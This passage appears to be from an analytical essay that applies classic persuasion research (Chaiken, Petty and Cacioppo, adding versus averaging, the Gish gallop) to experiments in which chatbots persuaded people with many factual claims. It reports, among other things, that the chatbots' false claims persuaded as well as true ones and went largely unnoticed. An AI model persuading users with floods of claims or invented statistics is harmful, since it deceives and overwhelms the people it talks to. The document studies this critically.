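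Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, varied the number of arguments in a message. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours or that the university should switch to trimesters. He gave either two or six arguments, and he either praised or insulted undergraduates. Chaiken told some students they would later discuss the same topic, which gave them a reason to think about it. The others expected to discuss a different topic.

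The table shows how far the students moved toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale. Each figure is the unweighted average of Chaiken's results for the likable and the unlikable administrator.

| | Two arguments | Six arguments | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss this topic | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Expected to discuss another topic | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The gain was statistically significant for the students who expected to discuss the topic (1.7) but not for the others (0.8). Chaiken concludes that involved readers respond to the content of a message, while uninvolved ones respond to the speaker. But the difference between the two gains was not itself significant (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't establish that the groups differ. With 183 students divided among eight conditions, it gives decent evidence that six arguments persuade more than two, but only weak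 evidence about who responds more to the extra arguments.

Most of the gain among involved students also came from the unlikable administrator, who moved them by 0.5 points with two arguments and 3.3 with six. The likable one moved them by 2.2 points with two arguments and 2.8 with six. Perhaps people need more arguments to be persuaded by someone who has just insulted them than by someone they like.

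Students remembered 2.8 arguments on average after reading six and 1.6 after reading two. Tripling the number of arguments less than doubled the number they remembered. A count of a chatbot's claims may likewise be much higher than the number the listener takes in.

Chaiken's second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, compared one argument from a likable speaker with five from an unlikable one. Students who read that the university might adopt trimesters in 1981 were persuaded slightly more by the five arguments (3.7 points compared with 2.8, not significant). Students who read that any change would wait until 1985, and so had less at stake, were persuaded much more by the likable speaker (4.7 compared with 2.2, significant). But because the number of arguments and the speaker's likability changed together, the second result may have had nothing to do with how many arguments students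 read.

### Three arguments or nine, strong or weak

Petty and Cacioppo varied the number of arguments and their quality separately in a 1984 study, *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality*. Students read a proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some read that the exam would start the next year, so they might have to take it, while others read that it would start in ten years, well after they had left. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak.

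Petty and Cacioppo chose the arguments with a pilot test. *Top 10 reasons*, a later paper on how many arguments to use, gives two examples. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. One weak argument was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates resembles racial discrimination. Afterwards the students rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

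| | Going from three to nine strong arguments | Going from three to nine weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam in ten years | more agreement | more agreement |
| Exam next year | more agreement | less agreement |

Students who would not have to take the exam responded to the number of arguments and hardly at all to their quality. Students who might have to take it responded to quality, so six more strong arguments made the case more persuasive to them and six more weak ones made it less persuasive.

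A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of the study, gives the same pattern. Let $p$ be the share of a person's judgment that comes from careful thought, $s$ the strength of the average argument, and $c$ the small boost that any argument gives by making the message look well supported. Then

$$\text{gain per extra argument} = p\,s + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.2 points, a strong argument has $s = 0.4$ and a weak one has $s = -0.3$:

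| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks little ($p = 0.1$) | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Thinks hard ($p = 0.9$) | +0.38 | −0.25 |

For people who think little about a message, each added argument makes it more persuasive, whatever the argument's quality. For people who think hard, added strong arguments make it much more persuasive and added weak ones make it much less so. These effects nearly cancel, averaging only 0.065 per argument, so a researcher who ignored quality might conclude that the number of arguments doesn't matter to these people. The formula assumes that every added argument of a given quality has the same effect, which may not hold for long messages.

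The left column matters most for chatbots. When all the arguments are strong, adding more of them persuades both kinds of listener more, so a rise in persuasion with the number of claims can't show how listeners are thinking.

Later studies have not always replicated the 1984 result. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, published in 1987, also compared three arguments with nine. Students in the involved group could vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect on either the involved or the uninvolved group. The arguments were of moderate quality, and the paper suggests that the mention of a final exam made both groups read diligently.

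That explanation fits the formula, since extra middling arguments ($s$ near zero) should have almost no effect on careful readers. But unless researchers measure elaboration independently, they can always reconcile a null result with the model by saying afterwards that people were thinking more, or less, than intended.

*Top 10 reasons* notes another limitation of the 1984 study, which compared strong arguments with specious ones, such as a comparison between exams and racial discrimination, but did not test arguments that were only fairly good. A chatbot's typical claim is probably closer to fairly good than to specious.

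### Trials and group discussions

Jurors have a duty to weigh what they hear, so a trial is a natural place to look for the central route. Calder, Insko and Yandell (1974) gave mock jurors a written trial and varied the number of arguments for the prosecution and the defense. The jurors' judgments shifted toward the side with more arguments, and Tormala and Petty cite the study as part of the evidence that more information persuades more. But the study can't show whether the jurors weighed the arguments or counted them, because either would favor the side with more arguments.

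A trial also has two sides, whereas someone talking to a chatbot that is trying to persuade her hears only one and has to think of any opposing arguments herself.

After a group discussion, people often hold a more extreme version of the view they leaned toward at the start. One explanation was that they want to match or outdo the others. In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that people shift mainly because they hear reasons they had not thought of, and that an argument everyone already knows has no effect, however good it is. If most people in a room lean toward a risky investment, most of the arguments they exchange will favor it, and each person will hear a few that are new to her.

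By this account, persuasion depends on how many arguments are new to the listener. If a chatbot makes $n$ claims and the listener already knows a share $k$ of them, she hears $n(1-k)$ new ones. Twenty claims about hospital waiting times might include 8 new ones for a nurse who knows 60% of them, and 18 for a student who knows 10%. The nurse should then be persuaded less, even if both listen equally carefully. The information prompt in the 2025 experiments told chatbots to prefer facts the user was unlikely to know, so it may have increased the share of new claims as well as the total, but the claim count measures only the total.

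### Evidence, statistics and named sources

Communication researchers have also tested whether the same argument persuades better when the speaker supports it with evidence. John Reinard reviewed fifty years of these experiments in 1988 and concluded that evidence has fairly consistent persuasive effects, which is unusual in a field where findings often conflict. A meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss (1997) found that statistics persuade somewhat better than stories. The 2025 chatbots likewise persuaded more with the information prompt than with the storytelling prompt.

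Daniel O'Keefe's 1998 meta-analysis compared messages that spell out their support with versions that leave it implicit. Messages that named the sources of their information, or stated their arguments more completely, were on average more persuasive, and readers found them more credible. The gains were small, but they make it more plausible that citations account for some of the persuasion that researchers attribute to the number of claims.

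Evidence can also substitute for a speaker's credibility. Chaiken describes an earlier finding by James McCroskey that credibility made a significant difference only when the message contained little evidence. This may be one reason chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs equally well whether or not people think they are talking to a human.

These experiments mostly compared messages with and without evidence, or messages that differed by a few items. They provide little information about messages with 35 claims, which few people would write.

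### Similar movement in most groups

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues from a large set of survey experiments that information moves people slightly toward the position it supports, and by a similar amount whether they are Democrats or Republicans, young or old, supporters or opponents. Because the groups start with different views and shift together, they still disagree afterwards. Coppock also argues that evidence almost never backfires by making opponents of a policy more opposed, which political scientists had long worried about.

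If two groups rate a policy at 30 and 70, and both move up 4 points after reading the same evidence, they end at 34 and 74. The gap is still 40 points, so to a casual observer the evidence seems to have had no effect.

Coppock's account describes how the effect is distributed, but it doesn't settle how many facts persuasion takes or how carefully people consider them. It does make the two-route theories look less important for politics, because if most groups respond alike, motivation and ability either hardly vary between those groups or don't change the response much.

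The chatbot experiments partly fit the idea that different groups move in parallel. Everyone was supposed to move toward the chatbot's side, and people who initially disagreed moved further than average, so the movement was not parallel. But they also had more room to move on the scale. A fair test would compare groups with equal room, such as Labour and Conservative supporters who both start at 40.

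### Objections to the two routes

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses O'Keefe's objection that the elaboration likelihood model doesn't define a strong argument independently of whether it persuades. Petty and Cacioppo call an argument strong if people who think about it have mostly favorable thoughts, so the claim that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers is nearly true by definition. Their definition also gives writers no way to tell a strong argument from a weak one except by trying both on readers.

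"Quality" may also mix two properties, how desirable a consequence is and how likely it is. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the usual materials confuse the two. In an argument for free buses in Northby, "more people would get to work" describes a desirable consequence, and "ridership rose by 30% in Eastby" makes that consequence seem more likely. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the two separately and found that texts describing more desirable consequences were more persuasive.

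Fact-checkable claims mostly support the idea that something will happen, and the listener still has to decide whether she wants it. If the classic results depend mainly on how desirable the outcome is, they are a poor guide to the effect of adding statistics.

"Involvement" also has several meanings. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled earlier studies and distinguished involvement based on a person's interests from involvement based on their values. When the outcome would affect people, involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, weak ones less persuasive, as Petty and Cacioppo predict. When the issue touched their values, involved people were harder to persuade. A dispute about immigration is more like these value-related issues than an exam requirement is.

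*The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* likewise calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable". It proposes that a personal stake leads to unbiased thinking only if people know little about the topic. A person with strong political views and plenty of knowledge may think hard about a chatbot's claims mainly to reject them.

Some researchers doubt that there are two separate routes. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a meta-analysis of supporting information, Stiff prefers the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's model, in which attention expands as a task demands more of it. Under this model, a motivated listener could examine the claims and also be impressed by their number. The formula above also allows this mixture, but more of one means less of the other.

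Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, go further and argue that cues and arguments are the same kind of thing. "She is an expert, and experts are usually right" is a piece of evidence with a general rule attached. "Eastby's ridership rose by 30%, and Northby is similar" has the same form. In the older experiments, the cue was usually short and easy to grasp while the arguments were long, which may be why unmotivated readers used the cue. When Kruglanski and Thompson made the description of the speaker long and detailed, readers had to be motivated to use it, as with arguments.

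In their view, someone persuaded by the number of claims is making an ordinary inference: "There are many reasons for this policy, so it is probably a good one." Whether that inference is reasonable depends on where the reasons come from. It is usually right when they come from a human expert, but much weaker when they come from a chatbot that can produce 35 claims for either side of almost any issue.

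The difficulty of the text is also central to the single-route account. A short statistic in plain words should persuade even people who are barely paying attention, while a complicated one should persuade only people willing to work through it.

### What the theories predict for a claim-dense chatbot

All of these accounts predict that a chatbot that makes more claims will be more persuasive, as long as the claims are good, new to the listener and easy to follow. They differ on which listeners should respond most.

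| Account | Why extra claims persuade | Who should respond most to extra claims |
|---|---|---|
| Central route | each one is another reason | people with a stake in the issue and the ability to follow, if the claims are strong |
| Number as a cue | many claims suggest a good case | people with little interest or knowledge, even if the claims are weak |
| New arguments | each one may be a reason the listener had not considered | people who have heard few arguments for that side |
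| Coppock's parallel movement | each one may carry information | most groups, by similar amounts |
| Single route | each one is evidence, and so is their number | people whose motivation matches the difficulty of the claims |

The central route and the cue predict opposite results when the claims are weak. With the earlier made-up numbers, 20 additional weak claims would add 3 points for someone who thinks little and subtract 5 for someone who thinks hard. In the 2025 experiments, prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade more. We can't tell from the experiments whether this happened because the chatbots' claims were mostly good enough to persuade people who scrutinized them or because most participants weren't scrutinizing them.

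False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and listeners rarely noticed them. The listeners may still have been thinking carefully, because a false claim can be a strong argument. Thinking hard protects people much better from bad reasoning than from invented numbers. If a chatbot invents a saving of £340 million in Denmark, a careful listener who knows nothing about Danish budgets has good reason to take it seriously.

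Some features of the chat format probably increase elaboration, while others reduce it. Participants had to type replies, which requires more thought than reading a transcript, and they stayed longer than they had to. But the software chose the issue, most participants had no special stake in it, and in the 2026 experiments long replies appeared almost instantly. Readers who can't keep up with the text are less able to evaluate it, so adding claims could itself lead them to count the claims rather than evaluate them.

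Warnings are the clearest case so far in which the listener's state changed the result. Petty and Cacioppo list a warning of persuasive intent among the things that affect how people process a message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 2026 experiment, warned participants heard slightly more claims than unwarned ones but were persuaded less, so the number of claims can't explain the difference. The warning may have made people examine the claims more closely, or trust the chatbot less without examining them.

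### What the chatbot experiments did not measure

Testing the two-route theories requires a measure of argument strength, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiments provide a suitable one. In the 2025 experiments, participants rated the strength of the chatbot's arguments across the whole conversation only after it ended, so being persuaded may have raised their ratings. Petty and Cacioppo avoided this problem in 1984 by having other people judge the arguments beforehand.

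Researchers could do something similar with the existing transcripts. GPT-4o has already extracted the claims, and a few thousand would be enough to start with. People who had not taken part could read each claim alone and report whether it made the policy seem better or worse. Researchers could then check whether the persuasive prompts produced better claims or only more of them. These ratings would not capture how well a chatbot fits its claims to a listener's objection.

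Researchers would also need to know how much listeners were thinking. Chaiken gave students three minutes to write down their thoughts, and two raters sorted these into thoughts about the message and thoughts about the speaker. Favorable thoughts about the message correlated with opinion change at 0.41 among students who expected to discuss the topic and at 0.20 among the others. The number of arguments students remembered correlated with opinion change at 0.26 and 0.06 in the same two groups.

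The chatbot experiments contain some evidence about elaboration. Participants explained any change of mind in their own words, and their chat messages show some of the objections they raised. Someone who writes "I hadn't realized fares covered so little of the cost" has taken in a claim, while "it seemed to know a lot" suggests that the writer relied on a cue. People aren't always good at explaining their own opinions, so these texts wouldn't measure elaboration directly.

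Personal relevance is harder to study after an experiment is over. In one of the 2025 experiments, participants said how much the issue mattered to them, but people who care about an issue also tend to know more about it and hold firmer views. The older studies assigned relevance at random by changing a date. A chatbot experiment could do the same by telling half the participants that their own council will vote on free buses next month, and the other half that a distant council will. If researchers also varied the strength and number of the chatbot's claims, they would repeat the 1984 design with a persuader that can reply to participants.

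## What each additional claim adds

A chatbot that has made 12 claims can easily make 25 more. How much the extra claims persuade depends on how listeners combine them. Listeners might add up the claims, form an average impression of the case, or ignore most of them and respond to the one that matters to them.

### Adding, averaging and sampling

Suppose a listener hears $n$ arguments for free buses in Northby, and argument $i$ has a strength $s_i$ between 0 (worthless) and 10 (compelling). If she adds, her opinion depends on the total:

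$$T = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$$

If she averages, it depends on the mean:

$$M = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

In the sampling model, each argument has a small chance $p_i$ of winning her over, perhaps because it concerns her own commute, and otherwise has no effect. The chance that at least one argument succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose a listener has heard five arguments, each with a strength of 8 and a 10% chance of convincing her. The speaker then adds that passengers would no longer have to look for change. This is true and relevant but minor, so its strength is 2 and its chance of convincing her is 2%.

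| | Five strong arguments | With the weak sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (total) | 40 | 42 |
| Averaging (mean) | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Sampling (chance of convincing her) | 41% | 42% |

The sixth argument raises the total and lowers the average. Under sampling, it adds almost nothing, because it matters only if the first five have failed, and even then it works only one time in fifty.

A plain average has an odd consequence, which is that one argument of strength 8 persuades as well as five of them. The psychologist Norman Anderson, whose information integration theory is the main source of the averaging model, avoided this by treating a person's initial opinion $a_0$ as another item in the average, with its own weight $w_0$:

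$$M = \frac{w_0 a_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_n}{w_0 + n}$$

If the listener starts at 2 and her initial opinion weighs as much as five arguments, five arguments of strength 8 bring her to (10 + 40) / 10 = 5. A sixth of strength 2 lowers this to 52 / 11 = 4.7, but a sixth of strength 6 raises it to 5.1, though it is weaker than the other five. Under this version of averaging, an extra argument does harm only if it is weaker than her present opinion of the case. Fairly ordinary arguments can therefore move someone who is still unconvinced.

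### When extra arguments backfired

In Anderson's experiments in the 1960s, people judged a person from a list of traits, and adding mildly favorable traits to very favorable ones often lowered their judgment. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) argue in *The Presenter's Paradox* that people who put a message together don't expect this. In one of their studies, 11 of 12 people who imagined selling an iPod chose to include a free song download to make the package seem more valuable. But buyers offered an average of $177 with the download and $242 without it. Only 42 people named a price, and their offers varied widely, so the $65 difference is a rough estimate.

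*Top 10 reasons* applies the same idea to persuasive arguments. It compares real public information campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something with versions that kept only the strongest. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales.

| Campaign | Participants | Strongest reasons only | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to quit smoking | 34 smokers | 5.36 (two reasons) | 3.90 |
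| Likelihood of voting | 107 students | 6.25 (three reasons) | 5.54 |
| How convincing an ad for a university was | 223 adults | 4.48 (one reason) | 4.01 |

The smoking list included both heart attacks and better-smelling clothes. All the reasons were true and relevant, so bad arguments that made the writer look foolish can't explain the losses.

The evidence is weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. All three differences have p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05. Even if the effects were real, studies this small would usually miss some and detect others clearly, so three narrowly significant results suggest that the true effects are smaller than the measured ones. The drop among smokers also looks too large for averaging alone to explain. When participants rated the reasons one at a time, the two strong ones averaged 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight averaged 5.79, for an average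 of 5.95 across all ten. Yet smokers who read the whole list rated the severity of smoking's consequences at only 4.80, compared with 6.39 for those who read two reasons.

A fourth study, on reasons to exercise, measured how much participants enjoy thinking. Those who enjoy it had stronger intentions to exercise after three reasons than after ten (4.99 compared with 3.66). Those who don't had slightly stronger intentions after ten, but the difference was not significant. With 54 participants, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that averaging takes some effort.

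Irrelevant information can also weaken a case. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this "dilution effect" in 1981. For example, people who know that a student studies 30 hours a week might become less confident that she will get good grades after hearing her favorite color. Mentioning the date of Northby's first bus could weaken the case for free fares in the same way, even though it would raise the claim count by one.

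Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson found a more specific limit in advertising when they showed people ads, such as one for a shampoo, that made between one and six positive claims. According to SmartCompany, impressions improved up to the third claim and got worse from the fourth. Healthcare Success' *How to Persuade, Charm and Convince* quotes their explanation that the fourth claim makes consumers see "all the claims with skepticism". Unlike with averaging, even a strong fourth claim would then do damage. If three claims are worth 2 points each, they add up to 6. A fourth would bring the total to 8, but if it also made the reader discount every claim by half, the ad would be left with 4.

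The limit depends on what readers know and how much attention they pay. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* reports that it does not apply when the audience thinks the source has no motive to persuade. SmartCompany reports that readers who had to memorize a seven-digit number were not skeptical. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) replicated the result only among consumers who were not picturing the product. So the best-documented harm from extra claims occurs when people recognize a sales pitch and have enough attention to spare to doubt it.

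### From 12 claims to 37

Across the 2025 prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.30 points per claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). If every claim added that much, 25 more would add

$$0.30 \times (37 - 12) = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) allows a rough check of the 2025 estimate. Its slow chatbot made about 12 claims and its ordinary one about 37. The ordinary chatbot was 4.2 points more persuasive (interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 0.17 points per additional claim. Even the bottom of the 2025 interval predicts a gap of 5.8 points, slightly more than the top of the 2026 interval.

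Going from 12 to 37 takes about 1.62 doublings, so a logarithmic curve gives

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx \frac{4.2}{1.62} \approx 2.6 \text{ points per doubling}$$

The 13th claim then adds about 0.30 points, the same as the 2025 estimate, and the 38th adds about 0.10.

Two averages can't show that the relation bends, however, because a straight line and many curves pass through both. The slow chatbot moved listeners by about 9.7 points relative to the control group, and the ordinary one by about 13.9. The table shows four shapes fitted to those two figures and extended in both directions. The averaging and sampling rows assume that all claims are equally good and that a chatbot that makes no claims persuades nobody.

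| Shape | 1 claim | 12 claims | 37 claims | 74 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.4 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| Averaging | 1.6 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Sampling | 1.3 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

On the averaging curve, a listener's initial opinion weighs as much as about ten claims, and no number of claims can move the average listener more than 17.5 points. On the sampling curve, each claim has a 9% chance of succeeding, so by the 37th claim almost everyone who can be convinced already has been. On both curves, each additional claim adds less than the one before it, but none makes the message less persuasive.

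In 2025, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, although it made only about three claims per conversation under most prompts. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points with fewer than five. Something besides claims was evidently persuading people in those conversations, so the straight line's prediction of 7.9 points for a chatbot that makes one claim is less implausible than it looks. The three curves start near zero and probably attribute too much of the effect to the first few claims. However, the logarithmic scale fits the 13 condition averages from 2026 closely, which is evidence for a bend.

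The 2025 data alone don't show that each claim adds less as the number of claims rises. The 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues picked as most persuasive contained about 17 more claims than average and moved people 6.5 points further, or 0.38 points per additional claim. That is more than the overall estimate of 0.30, though those conversations also differed from the average in other ways.

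The case for diminishing returns rests largely on comparing two studies, which used different models, issues and ways of varying the number of claims. They may also have counted claims differently. If the 2026 extractor split sentences more finely and found 1.8 times as many claims in the same text, the two chatbots would differ by about 14 claims under the 2025 counting rule. At 0.30 points per claim, 14 claims would add 4.2 points, which equals the observed difference. The estimate of 2.6 points per doubling would stay the same, because multiplying both counts by 1.8 doesn't change their ratio.

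Returns in these experiments could also appear to diminish because the attitude scale has limited room at the top. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed (the 25th percentile of initial attitudes) and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favorable (the 75th). The limited room may partly explain this difference.

The other explanation is incomplete reading, since some participants must have skimmed the ordinary chatbot's long replies. If a participant read only half of the 37 claims, the count overstates how many she took in, and each claim she did read may have persuaded her as much as it would have among fewer claims.

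### Why the chatbots' extra claims have not backfired

If the limit of three claims held for conversations, a chatbot that made 37 should have done worse than one that made 12. The closest thing to such a result is in the 2025 comparison of models, where Grok-3 made more claims than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o but moved people by only 9.1 points, compared with 11.8. Grok-3 may have diluted its case, but the two models differ in so many other ways that this is only a hint. Neither study randomly added weak claims to an otherwise identical conversation.

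Extra claims may have done no harm because participants were less on guard than someone reading an ad. They could presumably tell that their partner was arguing for something, but they had less reason to suspect a sales motive. In Shu and Carlson's account, the skepticism depends on that suspicion. A direct test would warn some listeners but not others, and give each group either few or many claims. If the advertising result carries over, extra claims should help the unwarned group more.

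Rotman School of Management describes a related prediction that, in social media posts and reviews, giving nine arguments instead of three would make a writer seem both more expert and more biased, and that the two impressions would cancel out. A chatbot may not seem more biased if people think it has no stake in the outcome.

The chatbots' claims may also have seemed about equally strong throughout. The designers of the smoking campaign needed ten true reasons, so after heart attacks and lung cancer they had to include weaker ones, such as the smell of clothes. A chatbot that runs short of good material can produce another precise statistic, which may be false but doesn't sound weak. Averaging depends on how strong a claim seems to the listener, so it predicts smaller and smaller gains, but no loss, as long as each new claim seems stronger than the listener's present opinion of the case.

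If so, a rule requiring accuracy could also change the shape of the curve. A chatbot limited to true claims might run out of strong ones by the 20th, and adding weaker ones could then make it less persuasive.

The one-sided format probably helps too, because no opponent can pick out the weakest of 37 claims and use it to discredit the others.

The claims also arrived over several turns. *Top 10 reasons* suggests that people average when they see arguments as a single list, and that a delay between arguments might lead them to add instead. In an experiment by Weaver and colleagues, people induced to judge a package piece by piece came closer to adding, while people induced to judge it as a whole averaged. A conversation in which the listener replies after every message is more piecemeal than a poster, so it should favor adding. However, Weaver and Garcia found in *The adding-and-averaging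 effect in bundles of information* that people add when they see two bundles side by side but average when they judge one alone. A participant talks to only one persuader at a time, which should favor averaging.

Another possible explanation is low scrutiny. If weak arguments reduce persuasion only when readers put effort into evaluating them, as the exercise study suggests, weak arguments would do no harm among people who skim long replies. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). This could be because knowledge helps people spot weak claims, or because these listeners had already heard some of the claims.

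*AI out-persuades expert humans* also has some evidence against low scrutiny. On Petty and Cacioppo's model, if the AI's messages had left listeners less chance to think, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so 14% of the AI's effect remained and 5% of the humans'. Both remaining effects are small and uncertain, and the human one is indistinguishable from zero. There is no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, but these results can't rule out a moderate difference in how carefully people had listened.

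## Whether a claim-dense chatbot performs a Gish gallop

A Gish gallop is a debating tactic in which a speaker makes more claims than an opponent can answer in the time available, without regard to accuracy. In late 2025 a newspaper columnist applied the term to chatbots that persuade people with long lists of facts. The term comes from public debates, which differ from private chats in several ways, so the comparison may not fully hold even for a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

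### Debating Duane Gish

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop". She directed the National Center for Science Education, an American organization that defends the teaching of evolution, and scientists often asked her whether they should debate creationists. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, advised them not to. In the usual format, a creationist such as Duane Gish of the Institute for Creation Research could talk for 45 minutes or an hour before the scientist could reply.

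Many of the creationists' claims took one sentence to make but much longer to answer. In Scott's example, a creationist mentions that the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that the fossil record supports gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was talking about how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's opinion wouldn't settle the matter anyway.

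Answering a few claims well didn't help much either, because listeners remembered the others. They would think that the creationist was perhaps wrong about radiometric dating, but wonder why nobody had answered his point about polonium halos. Scott calls this the "Yeah, but..." syndrome. Most of the audience had also come to cheer for the creationist.

Scott's account has four elements: a large number of claims, little regard for whether they are true, too little time to answer them, and an audience that treats silence as concession. Later uses of the term have loosened two of them. In 1994 Scott wrote of "torrents of error", but in a 2023 newspaper column quoted by NCSE, she described a flood of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent can't refute in time. By that definition the claims can be true, as long as the speaker wouldn't mind if they were false.

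A Gish gallop no longer requires a time limit either. According to the word history *Gish gallop* (2024), people used the term mainly for debates about creationism until around 2010. That year the physicist Greg Gbur applied it to a web page listing 24 supposed counterexamples to Einstein's theory of relativity. Readers could take as long as they liked, but Gbur expected most of them to judge the page by the amount of "evidence" without looking closely.

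### Why answering takes longer than claiming

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019) traces his idea to a television argument between the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. The factor of ten is a quip rather than a measurement, but it is useful for reasoning about debates.

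Suppose a claim takes $m$ seconds to make and $r$ seconds to refute, and each speaker gets $T$ seconds. The first speaker makes $T/m$ claims and the second refutes $T/r$ of them, so the share of claims that get an answer is

$$\frac{T/r}{T/m} = \frac{m}{r}$$

If a claim takes 15 seconds to make and 150 seconds to refute, a 45-minute speech can contain 180 claims, and a 45-minute reply can refute 18 of them, or 10%. Giving both speakers twice as long wouldn't raise that share, because both numbers would double.

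Scott proposed a format in which a creationist gets ten minutes on one narrow topic and the scientist gets five to reply. By this formula, halving the reply time makes the problem worse. The narrow topic probably helps more than the short speeches do, because claims about one topic often share a mistake, so one explanation can answer several of them.

### Other ways to overwhelm people

Several related ideas also involve a lot of information, but they differ in what makes the information hard to deal with.

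| | What reaches the listener | Regard for accuracy | Why it is hard to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gish gallop | many different claims in one sitting | little | the time runs out |
| Long, sound case | many different claims | high | most of the claims are true |
| Repetition | one claim, many times | any | one good answer covers every repetition |
| Firehose of falsehood | many claims through many channels, all the time | none | there is no single speaker to answer |
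| Information overload | more than she can process, from any source | any | she can't tell what matters |

A long, sound case can look like a gallop to someone who doesn't know the subject. *Gish gallop* calls a flood of accurate and relevant information "squid ink". A transport economist with 37 good statistics on free buses would leave an opponent as short of time as Gish did. The difference appears only when someone checks the claims and finds that most of the economist's are accurate.

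*The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) describes Russian propaganda as a rapid and repetitive stream of messages with no commitment to truth or even consistency. As an example of inconsistency, RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) mentions the many competing explanations that propagandists spread after the passenger jet MH17 was downed over Ukraine. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments each argued for one position in one conversation, which is much closer to a debate speech. An operator running thousands of them on several platforms, with a different story for each audience, would come closer to the firehose model.

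Information overload is a condition of the listener and doesn't require a tactic. A truthful leaflet about pensions can cause it.

### Who has made the comparison

In a December 2025 column for Bloomberg Opinion, Parmy Olson called Gish galloping the "trick" behind the chatbots' success. She cited about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation and the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%. The column also ran in The Star as *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*.

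These figures are for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the information prompt. With that prompt, the model made far more claims than the average chatbot in the study.

The Decoder summed up the result as information overload, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the volume of evidence seemed to overwhelm people's ability to argue back. This explanation is a guess, because the 2025 experiments measured how far people's attitudes moved, not how many objections they thought of.

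*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that a rapid stream of claims leaves people "drowning in information", and suggests that long, fast messages may give them less chance to counterargue. But it also considers that people might come away better informed, depending on how accurate the claims are and what they would otherwise have heard.

In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford reads the 2025 results in nearly the opposite way from Olson. He calls them good news because evidence and argument worked better than psychological tricks. On this view, one would expect anyone who argues by giving reasons to make many claims. Stafford admits the inaccurate claims are a problem but expects people to stop trusting models that keep getting things wrong.

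### The time budget of one conversation

The 2026 study gives enough detail to estimate how much time a listener has for each claim. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the ordinary chatbot's six replies of 294 words come to about 1,760 words. Assume that the listener reads 250 words a minute, types 40 words a minute and writes 20 words per turn:

| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading 1,760 words | about 7 |
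| Typing 120 words | 3 |
| Everything else | about 4 |

Four minutes divided among 37 claims is about six and a half seconds each. If people read at 200 words a minute, they would have under four seconds per claim. The true figure may be lower still, because the 14-minute median includes conversations with human persuaders, who took much longer to reply. A few seconds is enough to notice that a claim is surprising or to remember a fact that contradicts it, but not to look anything up.

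The time needed to check a claim varies widely. A listener might confirm the population of Manchester in 30 seconds but need ten minutes or more to check a claim about savings in the Danish health service. The next table shows how long it would take, at three checking speeds, to check every claim made by each of the three kinds of persuader in the 2026 coaching experiment.

| Persuader | Claims | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
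|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | about 4.6 | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Slow chatbot | about 12 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| Ordinary chatbot | about 37 | 19 minutes | 74 minutes | over 6 hours |

If checking a claim takes two minutes, a listener who did little else could check nearly everything a debater said within the length of the conversation. Checking the ordinary chatbot's claims would take her more than an hour. Even at 30 seconds per claim, checking them would take longer than the conversation.

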